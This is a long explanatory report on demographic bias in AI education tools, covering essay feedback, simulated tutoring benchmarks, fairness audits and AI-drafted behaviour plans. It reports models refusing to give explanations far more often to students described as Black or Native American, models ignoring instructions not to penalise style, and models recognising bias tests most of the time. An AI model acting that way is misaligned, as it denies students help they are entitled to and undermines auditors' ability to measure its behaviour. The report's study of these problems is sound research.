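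The testing organisation ETS compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on 13,121 real essays. On a six-point scale, the model scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the human graders did, and White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower, according to the think tank FutureEd. Because each group wrote different essays, the difference between groups could reflect something other than race. Asian American students had a high average score from the human graders, 4.3, and a model that gives few top scores would lower their scores more.

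*Marked Pedagogies* tested models that are now old, and Sparks notes that it left out the newest ones even when it appeared. Tan and colleagues argue that bigger models will not fix the problem by themselves. The closest thing to a replication on newer models, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025), covers only gender. Du and colleagues tested six models on 600 student essays. They told the model that the essay came from John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed one. In a separate test they kept the prompt the same and swapped gendered words inside the essay, such as "he" for "she". They then converted each piece of feedback into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the versions were.

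Telling a model the student's gender shifted the feedback from GPT-5 mini slightly (an effect size of about 0.2), from GPT-4o mini moderately (about 0.6) and from Llama 3 8B strongly (above 1.1). It made no detectable difference to feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models, so some newer models seem to handle explicit gender labels better. But changing male words to female ones inside the essay shifted the feedback from all six. Some of that shift is harmless, since feedback on an essay about a girl will mention a girl, but that can't explain all of it, because changing female words to male ones made no significant difference on the main measure.

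The two studies' findings partly conflict on the direction of the bias. Du and colleagues found that feedback left more choice to the student under male cues and was more controlling under female ones. In *Marked Pedagogies*, feedback to girls used the softer "consider" and "may" more often than feedback to boys. Both show that gender can alter the wording, but neither establishes a stable pattern that a vendor could simply correct for, and neither measured whether any student learned less.

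### Grades that fall with informal writing

Software can also treat students differently without being given a label, because their writing differs. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways meant to keep its content. One version had grammar errors, one used informal language, and one used phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored the originals and rewrites from 1 to 10, with a prompt telling them not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

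Both models penalised the essays anyway. On average, Llama deducted 1.90 points for informal language, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.60 for grammar errors, while Qwen deducted 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30. The largest penalty had an effect size of 4.25, meaning the average penalty was more than four times the typical variation around it, so almost every essay lost about the same amount.

Maths and programming grades barely changed. Only one of the twelve comparisons in those subjects was statistically significant, a 0.40-point penalty from Qwen for non-native phrasing in maths, and one out of twelve could be chance. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as grading becomes more subjective. That seems right, but some of the essay penalty could be for a real loss of quality, because rewriting an argument in slang may make it less precise, whereas an equation stays correct. The researchers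 also wrote the answers themselves, and used only 20 essay questions and two models.

The result still matters for students like Dani. A student who writes "u gotta" or misplaces an article could lose more than a point out of ten on an essay, and telling the model to ignore style would not reliably prevent this.

### Why a system might need the label

Some students need feedback that takes their background into account, so the obvious response of telling the software nothing about them would not serve everyone. Suppose one of Dani's classmates arrived from Honduras in the autumn. A good tutor would explain the essay question in Spanish, perhaps accept a first draft in Spanish, and not mistake halting English for weak reasoning. Software that treated the classmate like everyone else would repeat the mistake that the Supreme Court identified in *Lau v. Nichols*.

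The English learner label produced the narrowest feedback in the experiment. None of the 20 words typical of feedback to English learners suggests translation or extra explanation of the task. The models corrected more English and discussed the argument less, which lowers the goal for these students when the label should have changed only how the models helped them reach it. Dani, whose label should have been removed last spring, did not need language support in the first place.

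Ideally, the software would adapt to what the student has written, but the evidence suggests that models do this poorly. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compared one university writing teacher with six models. The models saw the essay, its draft stage and, for revisions, the earlier feedback, but no identity labels. As drafts progressed, the teacher moved from asking for more detail to correcting mistakes and then to praise, which made up 85% of comments on final drafts. When given only the basic prompt, none of the models focused on praise in any comment on a final draft. The teacher also gave weaker students more reminders of what the assignment required and stronger students more praise. Each model changed at most one type of comment between weaker and stronger students,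 and two changed none. These are not the newest models, and another teacher might have worked differently.

Tan and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Adding a one-sentence label about the student often had about ten times the effect of the real student's characteristics or of the essay itself.

Tan and colleagues argue that it may be better for a system to respond to students' differences than to ignore them, as long as its designers decide how it should respond and disclose this. Most companies do not disclose how they prompt their models, so teachers can't tell whether a tool has a policy for English learners or just passes the label to the model.

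### Withholding labels or describing needs

Leaving out the label probably removes much of the problem. When Tan and colleagues put only a name in the prompt, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, some of the same language appeared, but the effects were smaller, less consistent and noisy. Teachers rarely type a student's race into a prompt. The greater risk is that software connected to a school's records adds it automatically, which a vendor can prevent by not sending it. This data minimisation protects privacy as well as fairness, and it would have protected families in Los Angeles.

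But *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could often infer a student's background from the essay itself. When it gave a definite answer about whether English was the student's first language, it was right 75–87% of the time. On some essay sets, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. Removing the labels therefore reduces the bias without eliminating it, and the classmate from Honduras loses the extra help.

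Another option is to describe what the student needs and leave out who the student is. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Frisco, Texas, built her own AI writing coach. She told Sparks that she gives it her rubric and a goal, for example that a student who usually writes one to three sentences should work up to four or five. She doesn't tell it whether a student is motivated, because motivation changes with the topic.

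Nobody has yet tested this remedy the way Tan and colleagues tested labels, but one of their results suggests that a vague description of need can work like a stereotype. "The student does not meet academic standards in this class" describes performance rather than identity, yet it still produced short, disapproving corrections. For the classmate, a more useful instruction might be "explain unfamiliar words in Spanish, comment on the argument first, and correct no more than two errors of grammar", which specifies what the model should do as well as what is wrong. Even then, the model might not fully comply, since the models in Jadhav and colleagues' study did not fully follow clear instructions about style. Writing such notes and keeping them current is also a lot to ask of a teacher with 130 students.

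### Teacher review and its blind spot

Tan recommends that teachers read AI feedback before students do, although The Hechinger Report notes that this slows down a tool whose main attraction is speed. How much this protects students depends on what teachers do with the drafts. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI comments that 117 teachers reviewed on a feedback platform, mostly in Brazil. The teachers sent 77.8% of the comments on unchanged, and 57 of the teachers never edited any.

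Many of those comments may have been fine. They averaged 43 words and responded to short answers in subjects such as chemistry and computing, which leave less room for stereotypes than essays do. The edits were also not always improvements for the student, because teachers often cut explanations down to brief corrections.

A more active role may work better. In the undergraduate trial, the software suggested comments and the teaching assistants wrote the feedback. They took about half of their comments from the AI's suggestions and edited 18% of the suggestions they adopted, including some taken from earlier teachers' comments. But even careful reviewers can miss bias that appears only across many comments. "I love your confidence" is reasonable to write to one girl. It becomes a concern only when girls get it instead of a request for evidence, and a teacher who reads one comment at a time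 can't see that.

A district could look for this pattern in a product by repeating the experiment on it. It could set up test accounts with different labels in their records, submit the same public essays through each, and compare the feedback, without using any real student's race or disability status. Tan and colleagues found that their word lists became fairly stable at about 300 essays per label. The district would also need to word each label in several ways. *Marked Pedagogies* used only one sentence per label, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the wording and position of items in an audit can change a model's decisions about as much as the demographic cues do.

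## A test of five AI tutors across student groups

Unlike an essay comment, a tutoring session involves many replies, so a label like Dani's could affect every hint. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, EPFL, September 2026) tested whether such labels change how AI tutors teach. The researchers had five tutors teach the same simulated student under nine descriptions. Most of the tutors showed gaps between groups, and the largest gaps involved first language. The headline figures don't show which students got the worse teaching, and some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

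### One student, nine descriptions

For maths, Zhao and colleagues started from SocraTeach, a collection of 35,151 problems with tutoring dialogues. They kept a problem only if its dialogue had at least four exchanges and two student mistakes, the student recovered after the last mistake, and the tutor never gave the answer away. That left 907 problems. They added 500 physics and 500 chemistry questions from SciQ, a set of science questions written by crowd workers.

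Meta's Llama 3.1 8B played the student every time. Its instructions described a struggling, unmotivated ninth-grader (an eighth-grader in science) who makes mistakes, gives up quickly and often asks for the answer. They didn't mention gender, income or language, so only the tutor's instructions specified the student's identity.

The instructions told the tutor to guide the student without giving away the answer. They also included one sentence that varied, such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." Each version described the student as female or male, native-born or an immigrant, a native speaker of English or of another language, or from a low-income, middle-class or high-income family, and mentioned only one of these characteristics. Each tutor discussed each question once under each of the nine descriptions, for at most ten turns. The main experiment had about 74,000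 conversations in total.

Three of the tutors were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model): Llama 3.1 8B again, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and TutorRL-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained further for tutoring. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1-70B, is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model retrained to reason like DeepSeek's R1. The fifth was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which the researchers ran on only 272 maths problems and 150 questions in each science because of the cost.

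### Scoring the teaching

Zhao and colleagues scored each tutor turn on five behaviours: whether the tutor spotted the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem down into a step for the student to do, left the student with something concrete to work out, and corrected gently. Suppose Dani tells a tutor that heavy balls fall faster than light ones. A tutor that asks what would happen if Dani tied a heavy ball to a light one has spotted the mistake and given Dani something to work out. A tutor that replies "Good thinking!" and moves on has done neither. The researchers also counted turns, words and questions.

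Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, judged every turn. To check it, three researchers in AI for education independently scored 180 turns from 18 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the researchers agreed with each other at 0.81 to 1.00, depending on the behaviour, and the judge agreed with them at 0.79 to 1.00. The researchers seem to have refined their scoring rules on the same 180 turns, so agreement on new conversations could be lower.

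The judge was weakest at rating step-by-step guidance and whether the tutor left the student something to do, because it gave credit for questions that the tutor then answered itself. In one chemistry conversation, the tutor asked why a "supercritical" fluid has that name and then gave the reason. Zhao and colleagues argue that this leniency affects every group equally and so cannot create a gap. They are probably right, but the leniency could hide a gap. If a tutor answered its own questions more often for immigrants than for native-born students, the judge would still give both groups full credit.

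### How the effect size works

For each question, Zhao and colleagues subtracted a tutor's score under one description from its score under another. They then ranked the differences by size, ignoring plus and minus signs, and added up the ranks of the positive differences (W+) and of the negative ones (W−). The effect size is

r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−)

Suppose that on six questions the share of mistakes a tutor spots differs between two descriptions by +0.2, −0.1, +0.3, +0.4, −0.05 and +0.15. Ranked from smallest to largest, ignoring signs, the differences are 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The positive differences have ranks 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to W+ = 18, and the negative ones have ranks 1 and 2, which add up to W− = 3. So r = (18 − 3)/21, or 0.71. It would be 1 if the tutor had spotted a larger share of mistakes under the first description on every question, and 0 if W+ and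 W− were equal.

This r measures how consistently one description comes out ahead, not by how much, though larger differences get more weight. If all six differences were a tenth as large, r would still be 0.71. A tutor that treats one group only slightly worse on nearly every question could therefore have a high r, even though the difference may not matter to a student.

To summarise hundreds of such effects, the researchers averaged the absolute values across the five behaviours. They treated an average of 0.10 or more as a meaningful gap.

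### The gaps between groups

| Tutor | First-language gap in physics | Average gap, identity stated | Physics gap, names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.081 | 0.113 | 0.185 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.149 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.281 | 0.115 | 0.155 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.206 | 0.115 | 0.136 |

The middle column averages over three subjects and four characteristics (gender, immigration, first language and income). The two largest first-language gaps were both in physics and came from the two most capable tutors, DeepSeek-R1-70B and GPT-5-mini. Averaged over every tutor and subject, the gaps are 0.12 for first language, 0.10 for both immigration and income, and 0.08 for gender. Only first language stands out in these averages, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration both produce bigger gaps than gender and income.

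Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable tutors, had the smallest gaps when the instructions stated the student's identity. In a second experiment, the instructions gave only a name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. Llama then had the largest gap in physics, 0.205, between names that differed in both gender and ethnicity. So a tutor can apparently pass a test with stated identities and still fail one with names. But the experiment used only one name per group, so it can't separate the effect of the word "Wei" from the effect of being an Asian boy.

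TutorRL-7B is Qwen2.5-7B with further training to teach better, so comparing the two indicates how that training affects bias. In physics, the gap in how gently the tutor corrected mistakes fell from 0.294 to 0.163. The gap in spotting mistakes roughly halved in chemistry but rose in maths (0.102 to 0.165) and physics (0.150 to 0.212). The training made the tutor a better teacher but also more sensitive to students' first language, which matters for students like Dani. The first-language gap grew in all three subjects and doubled in maths. The average gap fell only from 0.113 to 0.095, because the training reduced some gaps and widened others.

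### What the averages hide

An average of unsigned effects can't show which group gets worse teaching. DeepSeek-R1-70B's average of 0.281 combines five effects that don't all favor the same language group. The tutor spotted one group's mistakes far more reliably (an r of 0.632) and corrected them more gently. It gave the other group more step-by-step questions and clearer tasks, and gave away the answer less often. Which group got worse teaching depends on which of these helps a student most, and the published tables don't show which language group is which.

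GPT-5-mini's five effects in physics are all in the same direction as DeepSeek's, so the two may share a pattern. But TutorRL-7B favoured the opposite group in spotting mistakes (r = 0.395). A vendor that applied the same correction for bias against non-native speakers to every tutor might make one of these tutors fairer and another less fair.

Averages of unsigned r values are also above zero even when a tutor treats everyone alike. If a label has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so W+ − W− has a mean of zero and a variance of 1² + 2² + … + n² for n questions, or about n³/3. Since r is W+ − W− divided by the total of the ranks, about n²/2, its standard deviation is about 1.15/√n. The absolute value of r therefore averages about 0.92/√n, which is 0.04 for 500 questions and 0.075 for 150.

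Many pairs of conversations will have had identical scores, which leaves fewer questions to compare and raises the average gap that chance alone would produce. If half of the 150 questions tied, that gap would be about 0.1, the level at which Zhao and colleagues call a gap meaningful. The gaps of 0.281 and 0.206 are well above what chance would produce, so chance is a poor explanation for them. Many of the gaps near 0.10 are much less secure. GPT-5-mini has the fewest questions and therefore the largest gap expected from chance, so some of its apparent unfairness comes from its small sample.

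The published margins of error look wrong, so we can't use them to tell which gaps are real. Zhao and colleagues describe 95% intervals calculated by bootstrapping, which means resampling the questions many times and recording how much r varies. These intervals normally narrow as the number of questions grows, but two of them are almost the same width despite very different numbers of questions. For step-by-step guidance by first language in maths, Qwen's effect from 907 questions is −0.098, with an interval from −0.237 to 0.041, and GPT-5-mini's from 272 questions is −0.096, with an interval from −0.234 to 0.042.

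The two intervals are almost equally wide, though Qwen's should be about half as wide as GPT-5-mini's. Each interval in the tables extends on both sides of the effect by 0.10 plus 0.4 times the size of the effect, up to a limit of 0.28, regardless of the number of questions. Resampling would not produce that pattern. Zhao and colleagues record a "fairness violation" when an interval excludes zero, which under this pattern happens whenever the effect is larger than about 0.17. They have released their data and code, so other researchers can recalculate the intervals.

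### A student played by a language model

Zhao and colleagues give two good reasons for using a simulated student. Keeping the student fixed makes it easier to attribute differences to the tutor, and an audit designed to provoke biased teaching should not expose real children to it. Districts may soon rely on this kind of evidence, because the teachers' union privacy standard allows synthetic data in its fairness studies.

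Simulated students make mistakes differently from children. In a test described by Education Week (2025), no model's simulated students matched the maths and reading performance of real students in fourth, eighth or twelfth grade. Without a stated grade level, they scored far above real students. Ekaterina Kochmar, who researches language technology for education, explained that models learn to favour correct answers, so it is hard to make them answer wrongly and harder still to make them do so in a particular pattern. Zhao and colleagues had to include the instruction "Do NOT immediately know or guess the correct answer".

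The student in the test also showed no sign of still learning English. Its writing was the same under every description, including the one that told the tutor its first language was not English. The test is therefore a good one for stale labels like Dani's, where an old label contradicts fluent work. It cannot measure how well a tutor teaches someone who is still learning English. Such a student may need different teaching, and the scoring would treat any difference as bias.

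A simulated student also adds noise because it responds to what the tutor writes, so one changed word in the first hint can lead to a different mistake and a different conversation. The test has no placebo, such as running the same tutor twice on identical instructions, which would have measured how large the gaps are when nothing has changed. Llama 3.1 8B played both the student and one of the tutors, so the tutor with the smallest stated-identity gaps was paired with a copy of itself.

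Zhao and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gender gaps came from the tutor and how much from the student. They told the student model that it was female or male, and told the tutor that the student was the same gender or the opposite one. The gap was larger when the tutor was told the opposite gender in 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject. The researchers conclude that much of the bias comes from the tutor, but this doesn't follow. If the tutor's and student's effects add together when the genders match and one is subtracted from the other when they don't, a larger mismatched gap means that the two effects pull in opposite directions, which would be evidence that the simulated student changes its behaviour too. The result could also be chance, since a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 15 tosses about 6% of the time.

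Education Week (2026) lists Llama 3.1 8B among the models used in school products, so testing small models is less of a weakness than it may seem. More serious limitations are that none of the five tutors is among the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and that a school product adds its own instructions, filters and student records, any of which could increase or reduce a gap between student groups.

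### Thirty-six comparisons without a clear bias

*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also from September 2026, reached a very different result in hiring, lending and medical triage. Its two researchers tested a claim from a study of charitable aid, in which language models favoured minority applicants when rating applications one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applications side by side. If an audit's format can reverse its result, many disagreements about bias may come from the audits themselves.

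They sent 40,726 requests to five models that were newer than most of the EPFL tutors, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 profiles in each field and changed only the applicant's name, drawing on 40 pairs of names. Depending on the format, the models rated each profile from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four candidates. With four groups, three fields and three formats, there were 36 planned comparisons.

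None of the 36 contrasts was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Zhao and colleagues made 300 comparisons of individual behaviours in their main experiment and corrected only within the three income levels.

The null result does not rule out small disparities. The researchers planted disparities in some of the triage rankings to test whether their method would find them. It recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. In hiring, Black applicants got ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the aid study, and the researchers do not treat that difference as zero. Hiring was the only setting where they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

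Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by about a tenth of a place. This was nearly twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two was uncertain. The models always ranked four candidates with identical applications as equal, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the researchers asked an open-ended question about the purpose of these requests, the models called them bias tests 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications.

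When the researchers compared scores on the same applications, rewording the instructions changed the gap between Black and White applicants' scores by 0.01 points. One of their checks had initially seemed to show a drop of 0.32 points for Black applicants relative to White applicants, but the two groups had received different applications.

None of this refutes *EduFair-Bench*. A model that rates applicants fairly could still teach them differently, because a rating is a single number and a tutor makes many choices over ten turns. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* also used only names, and its researchers caution that explicit statements or dialect might produce other results. Its findings are still a reason to be careful with the EPFL results. A sentence announcing that the student is an immigrant is conspicuous, and a recent model might treat it more carefully than a child's passing remark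 about moving from another country.

A new study could combine the two by rerunning the EPFL conversations with a placebo sentence about a hobby, a planted gap of known size, dozens of names per group and a correction for multiple comparisons. If the first-language gaps held up, a district would have good reason to ask its vendor about them.

### When audits disagree about direction

Results also differ between audits within education. In the essay-feedback audit by Du and colleagues, stating a student's gender changed the feedback from Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the Llama tutor, far more than the feedback from GPT-5 mini. In the tutoring test by Zhao and colleagues, the average gender gap was larger for GPT-5 mini (0.120) than for Llama (0.057), though GPT-5 mini's smaller sample inflates its figure. The measures also differed, since Du and colleagues measured any change in the meaning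 of the feedback, while Zhao and colleagues measured five teaching behaviours. A model's fairness ranking on one task is therefore weak evidence of how fair it will be on another.

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues found a reversal within a single model in *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024), which appeared at a conference in 2025. They told models to act as a teacher and described the student with one of 27 characteristics, covering race, sex, disability, religion, income and national origin. In one task, the model chose among ready-made explanations of a subject at different levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated the text's American grade level with three readability formulas.

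When GPT-4o chose among short news articles, it gave harder ones to students described as physically disabled or neurodivergent than to students without those labels. When it wrote its own explanations, it wrote simpler ones for the labeled students. Both patterns can hurt students, who learn little from texts that are too hard or too easy. A vendor that tested only how its product selects lessons would miss the simpler explanations.

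The content of the explanations also changed. To explain exchange rates to a low-income student, GPT-4o described friends trading apples and oranges, but it assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. It linked border security to a student's possible personal connections only when the student was Hispanic. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose any explanation more than 90% of the time for students described as Black or Native American and under 20% of the time for everyone else. These refusals may come from a safeguard against bias, but they still leave the student without an explanation.

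Weissburg and colleagues report the highest bias for income and disability and the lowest for sex and race. That ranking is less reliable than the examples because their formula, as printed, divides each group's distance from the average by the spread among the groups in that category. If a category has only two groups, such as rural and urban students, each scores exactly 1 whether their explanations differ by a tenth of a grade or by five grades. The scores therefore reflect how the groups in a category are distributed relative to one another, but not how large the differences are. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested general-purpose models at a first meeting, with only one label describing the student, whereas a real tutor would soon have the student's work.

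### A tutor already in use

In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to what students encounter. They used LiveHint AI, a maths tutor from the American company Carnegie Learning, and changed only the underlying model. The team included all three researchers behind *Don't Forget the Teachers*. Carnegie Learning was a partner in the study, and its account appears in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025).

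The students were again simulated, but the researchers put the cues in the students' own messages, as in a real chat. They added "I am Spanish", changed American English to Indian English, or put in typos and slang. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than other models to switch to Spanish, and to add explanations and use simpler language when the student made typos or used slang.

Carnegie Learning's account gives no figures for these differences, and it is debatable whether they are harmful. Extra explanation might help a student who is struggling to write, but it might also seem condescending to a student who understands the maths but types carelessly. The company's AI engineering director wrote that LiveHint AI can use a different model for each part of the system, which lets the company replace one that behaves badly. Newer models will behave differently, so a company would need to repeat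 the test each time it changed models.

The company also handled consent more carefully than the law requires. As of July 2025, it had launched LiveHint AI only in districts that explicitly approved it, and only after sending parents letters that let them opt out. Students who opted out got a version without generative AI, and every student saw which version they were using before each session.

Carnegie Learning suggests letting students choose their language instead of having the software switch automatically. Weissburg and colleagues had also found that models often answered in Spanish when a student was described as Hispanic, even though the request was in English. With a menu, Dani's classmate from Honduras could choose explanations in Spanish and Dani could keep them in English, without the software guessing where either of them came from.

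## Behaviour plans that AI drafts for teachers

Dani can choose what to type to an AI tutor, but a teacher can also describe Dani to an AI tool that Dani never sees and put the tool's answer in Dani's school file. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, assessed four AI assistants for teachers: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated them a "Moderate Risk" as a group but judged them inadequate for high-stakes documents such as behaviour plans.

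A behaviour plan sets out how adults will respond when a student disrupts lessons or hurts someone, and what they will teach the student to do instead. Writing a good one starts with watching the student. Suppose a boy who reads badly throws his book whenever his turn comes to read aloud. If the teacher sends him out, he escapes the reading and learns that throwing books works. A better plan would teach him to ask for a break and get him help with reading. To write that plan, the teacher has to notice that the outbursts happen when he is due to read aloud, and a two-sentence description typed into an AI tool may leave that out.

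### The same student with different names

According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, the testers used MagicSchool's Behavior Intervention Suggestions tool and a Gemini shortcut labelled "Generate behavior intervention strategies". They described a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with white people and 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with Black people. Half the names in each set were male and half were female.

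Gemini's plan for "Annie" emphasised "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement (praise or rewards for good behaviour). The plan for "Lakeesha" included "immediate" responses to aggression and reinforcement of "desired behaviors". The plan for "Kareem" included only defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours, with no advice on reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

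Press accounts describe the pattern differently. Chalkbeat calls the plans for Black-coded names more punitive. Prothero (2025), in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*, quotes the assessment's wording that Kareem "tended to have little specific guidance". Coffey (2025), in *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools*, reports that white-coded female names got more supportive answers and Black-coded names got shorter, less helpful ones. A harsh plan may get a student sent out of class, while a thin one leaves the teacher without help. In essay feedback, by contrast, Tan and colleagues found extra praise for students labelled Black. Stereotypes could produce both patterns if a model has learned to praise Black students' writing but treat their anger as a threat.

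### Why one plan looks fine

Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Prothero that the plans for Black-coded names looked "pretty good" one at a time. Torney saw the differences only when comparing them as a group with the plans for white-coded names.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of the plans for white-coded names advise the teacher to calm the student down first, and 40% of the plans for Black-coded names do. A teacher whose plan for Kareem lacks that advice has no reason to be suspicious, because four in ten plans for white-coded names lack it too. Testers who compared 50 plans of each kind would expect to find the advice in about 30 and 20 of them. The standard error of the difference, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce, is √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/50 + 1/50)), or 10 percentage points. The 20-point gap is twice that, and chance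 would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in twenty. A teacher who writes three such plans a year will never have enough of them to notice the pattern. Real students also behave differently from one another, so any difference between two real plans could have an innocent explanation.

### What the test can support

The design was sound because the testers changed only the name and repeated the request many times. But neither the press release nor Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants*, the web version of the assessment, gives counts, scoring rules or a check on whether chance could explain the differences. Common Sense Media says its general method is to look for recurring patterns in the results and illustrate them with examples.

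People who look for patterns in a hundred plans will usually find some. If they consider twenty features, such as length, warmth and mentions of rewards, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of differing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ. Readers who can see the names may also judge the same sentence more harshly under "Lakeesha" than under "Annie". Comparing white girls with Black girls leaves only 25 plans in each group, so luck would produce a 20-point gap about one time in six. An "immediate" response to aggression also isn't necessarily harsh.

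Google and MagicSchool told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the result. In the statements that Chalkbeat and Prothero quote, neither company says how many plans it generated or which names it used. MagicSchool also explains on its website that it sends prompts to several models and can switch between them, so it may have used a different model from the one the testers used. The companies' replies therefore don't refute the finding. Outside readers could settle much of the dispute by scoring the hundred plans with the names hidden.

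The published evidence justifies switching off such a feature while someone checks it, but is not enough to estimate how much worse a Black student would fare. Black students in American schools already face more suspensions than white students, and harsher punishment for vaguely defined offences such as disruption, so even a small bias here would add to an existing bias. Independently of the names test, Common Sense Media also objects that a behaviour plan requires combining information from several sources over a long time, while these tools work from very little information.

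### What the companies changed

Citing an abundance of caution, Google turned off the shortcut in Google Classroom after Chalkbeat asked about the findings. Teachers with access to Gemini could presumably still type the request themselves. Although Torney had suggested that companies consider withdrawing such tools until they could improve them, MagicSchool kept its tool and said it would work with Common Sense Media on detecting bias. Its undated statement on responsible AI describes automated and human checks for bias, on-screen reminders, and "speed bumps" that make teachers pause before they use a sensitive plan.

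MagicSchool also forbids teachers to enter students' names. If every teacher obeyed, names could not bias the plans, and the company could fairly object that the testers broke its rules. But a busy teacher can easily forget the rule, and a description without a name may still mention that the student is a girl, has a disability or speaks Spanish at home. *MagicSchool earns a 95% privacy rating from Common Sense Privacy* (Wright, 2026) announces a better score from the same non-profit, but that score measures how the company handles data, not whether its behaviour plans are biased.

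### Gemini for schools in January 2026

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* of Gemini for schools, dated 9 January 2026, rated it high risk overall. Much of that rating concerns students' own use. Gemini gave a sixth-grader and a high school senior the same answers, wrote on average at an eleventh-grade level, and could miss signs of mental illness in long conversations. Administrators could not switch off conversations about mental health without switching off Gemini.

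The testers did not repeat the names test. They rated fairness a moderate risk, citing stereotyped images and maths problems with an "African context" that were all set in villages.

The testers also found that Gemini would draft documents with legal consequences for a student, including notices removing a student from school, stay-away orders, and a notice moving a student from a public school to a non-public one. Many of the drafts had significant errors of fact or policy, and Gemini did not indicate when it lacked the information to write them. Yet the testers rated its use of data a low risk, because Google does not train its models on students' data or use it for advertising. A district that checks only a product's privacy terms would therefore not learn that the product can produce damaging documents about students.

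### A student who never logs in

Most consent rules are written for software that the child uses. COPPA, for example, does not apply when a teacher types in a description of the child's behaviour. An opt-out from school devices, like the one Lower Merion used to offer, would not stop the teacher from doing this. FERPA allows a district with a suitable contract to share the information with the vendor without asking parents. A teacher who pastes identifiable details into a personal chatbot account is not covered by such a contract and may be breaking the law, but the family is unlikely to find out.

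Suppose Dani shoves a classmate during a week when Dani's parents are fighting at home. A teacher who doesn't know about the fights asks an AI tool for a behaviour plan, mentioning the shove and some missing homework. The tool suggests immediate consequences and a seat away from other students. The teacher changes a line and saves the plan. Next year's teacher reads in the file that Dani needs to sit apart, and may treat Dani as dangerous before they have met. If Dani moves to another district, FERPA allows the school to send the file there without the parents' consent.

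Requiring a parent's signature each time a teacher asks an AI tool for advice would go too far. Teachers look up strategies in books and ask colleagues about students without permission, and asking an AI tool a question that identifies nobody is not very different. The risk to Dani comes mainly from the plan in the file, so the family most needs to know that the plan exists and why, and to be able to get it changed.

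### Plans that schools must write with parents

American law already gives those rights, in part, to students with disabilities. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) requires schools to write an individualized education program (IEP) for each of more than 8 million students. The IEP lists the student's goals and services, and a team that includes the parents reviews it at least once a year. Parents must consent before the school first evaluates the child for special education and before it first provides services. If the child's behaviour gets in the way of learning, the team must consider positive ways to address it. Under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, some students who don't qualify for an IEP have a "504 plan" that lists accommodations such as extra time.

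A polished AI draft can undermine parents' part in the planning. Schools may bring a draft to the meeting, but they may not decide on the plan beforehand. In *Deal v. Hamilton County Board of Education* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled against a Tennessee district that had in effect decided to refuse the parents' preferred autism programme before the team met. If a teacher arrives with a plan that looks finished, parents could reasonably think the decision has already been made, even if it hasn't.

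The plan must also fit the particular child. Ariana Aboulafia, the lead author of a Center for Democracy & Technology report on AI and IEPs, told NPR (*Overworked and understaffed*, 2026) that models built on pattern recognition are to some extent "inherently incompatible with a process that legally requires individualization". But many plans were generic before teachers had AI, and older software offers menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman, a special education researcher at the University of Central Florida who is reviewing 1,100 IEPs written before the AI era, can often tell from repeated wording that one teacher wrote several of them.

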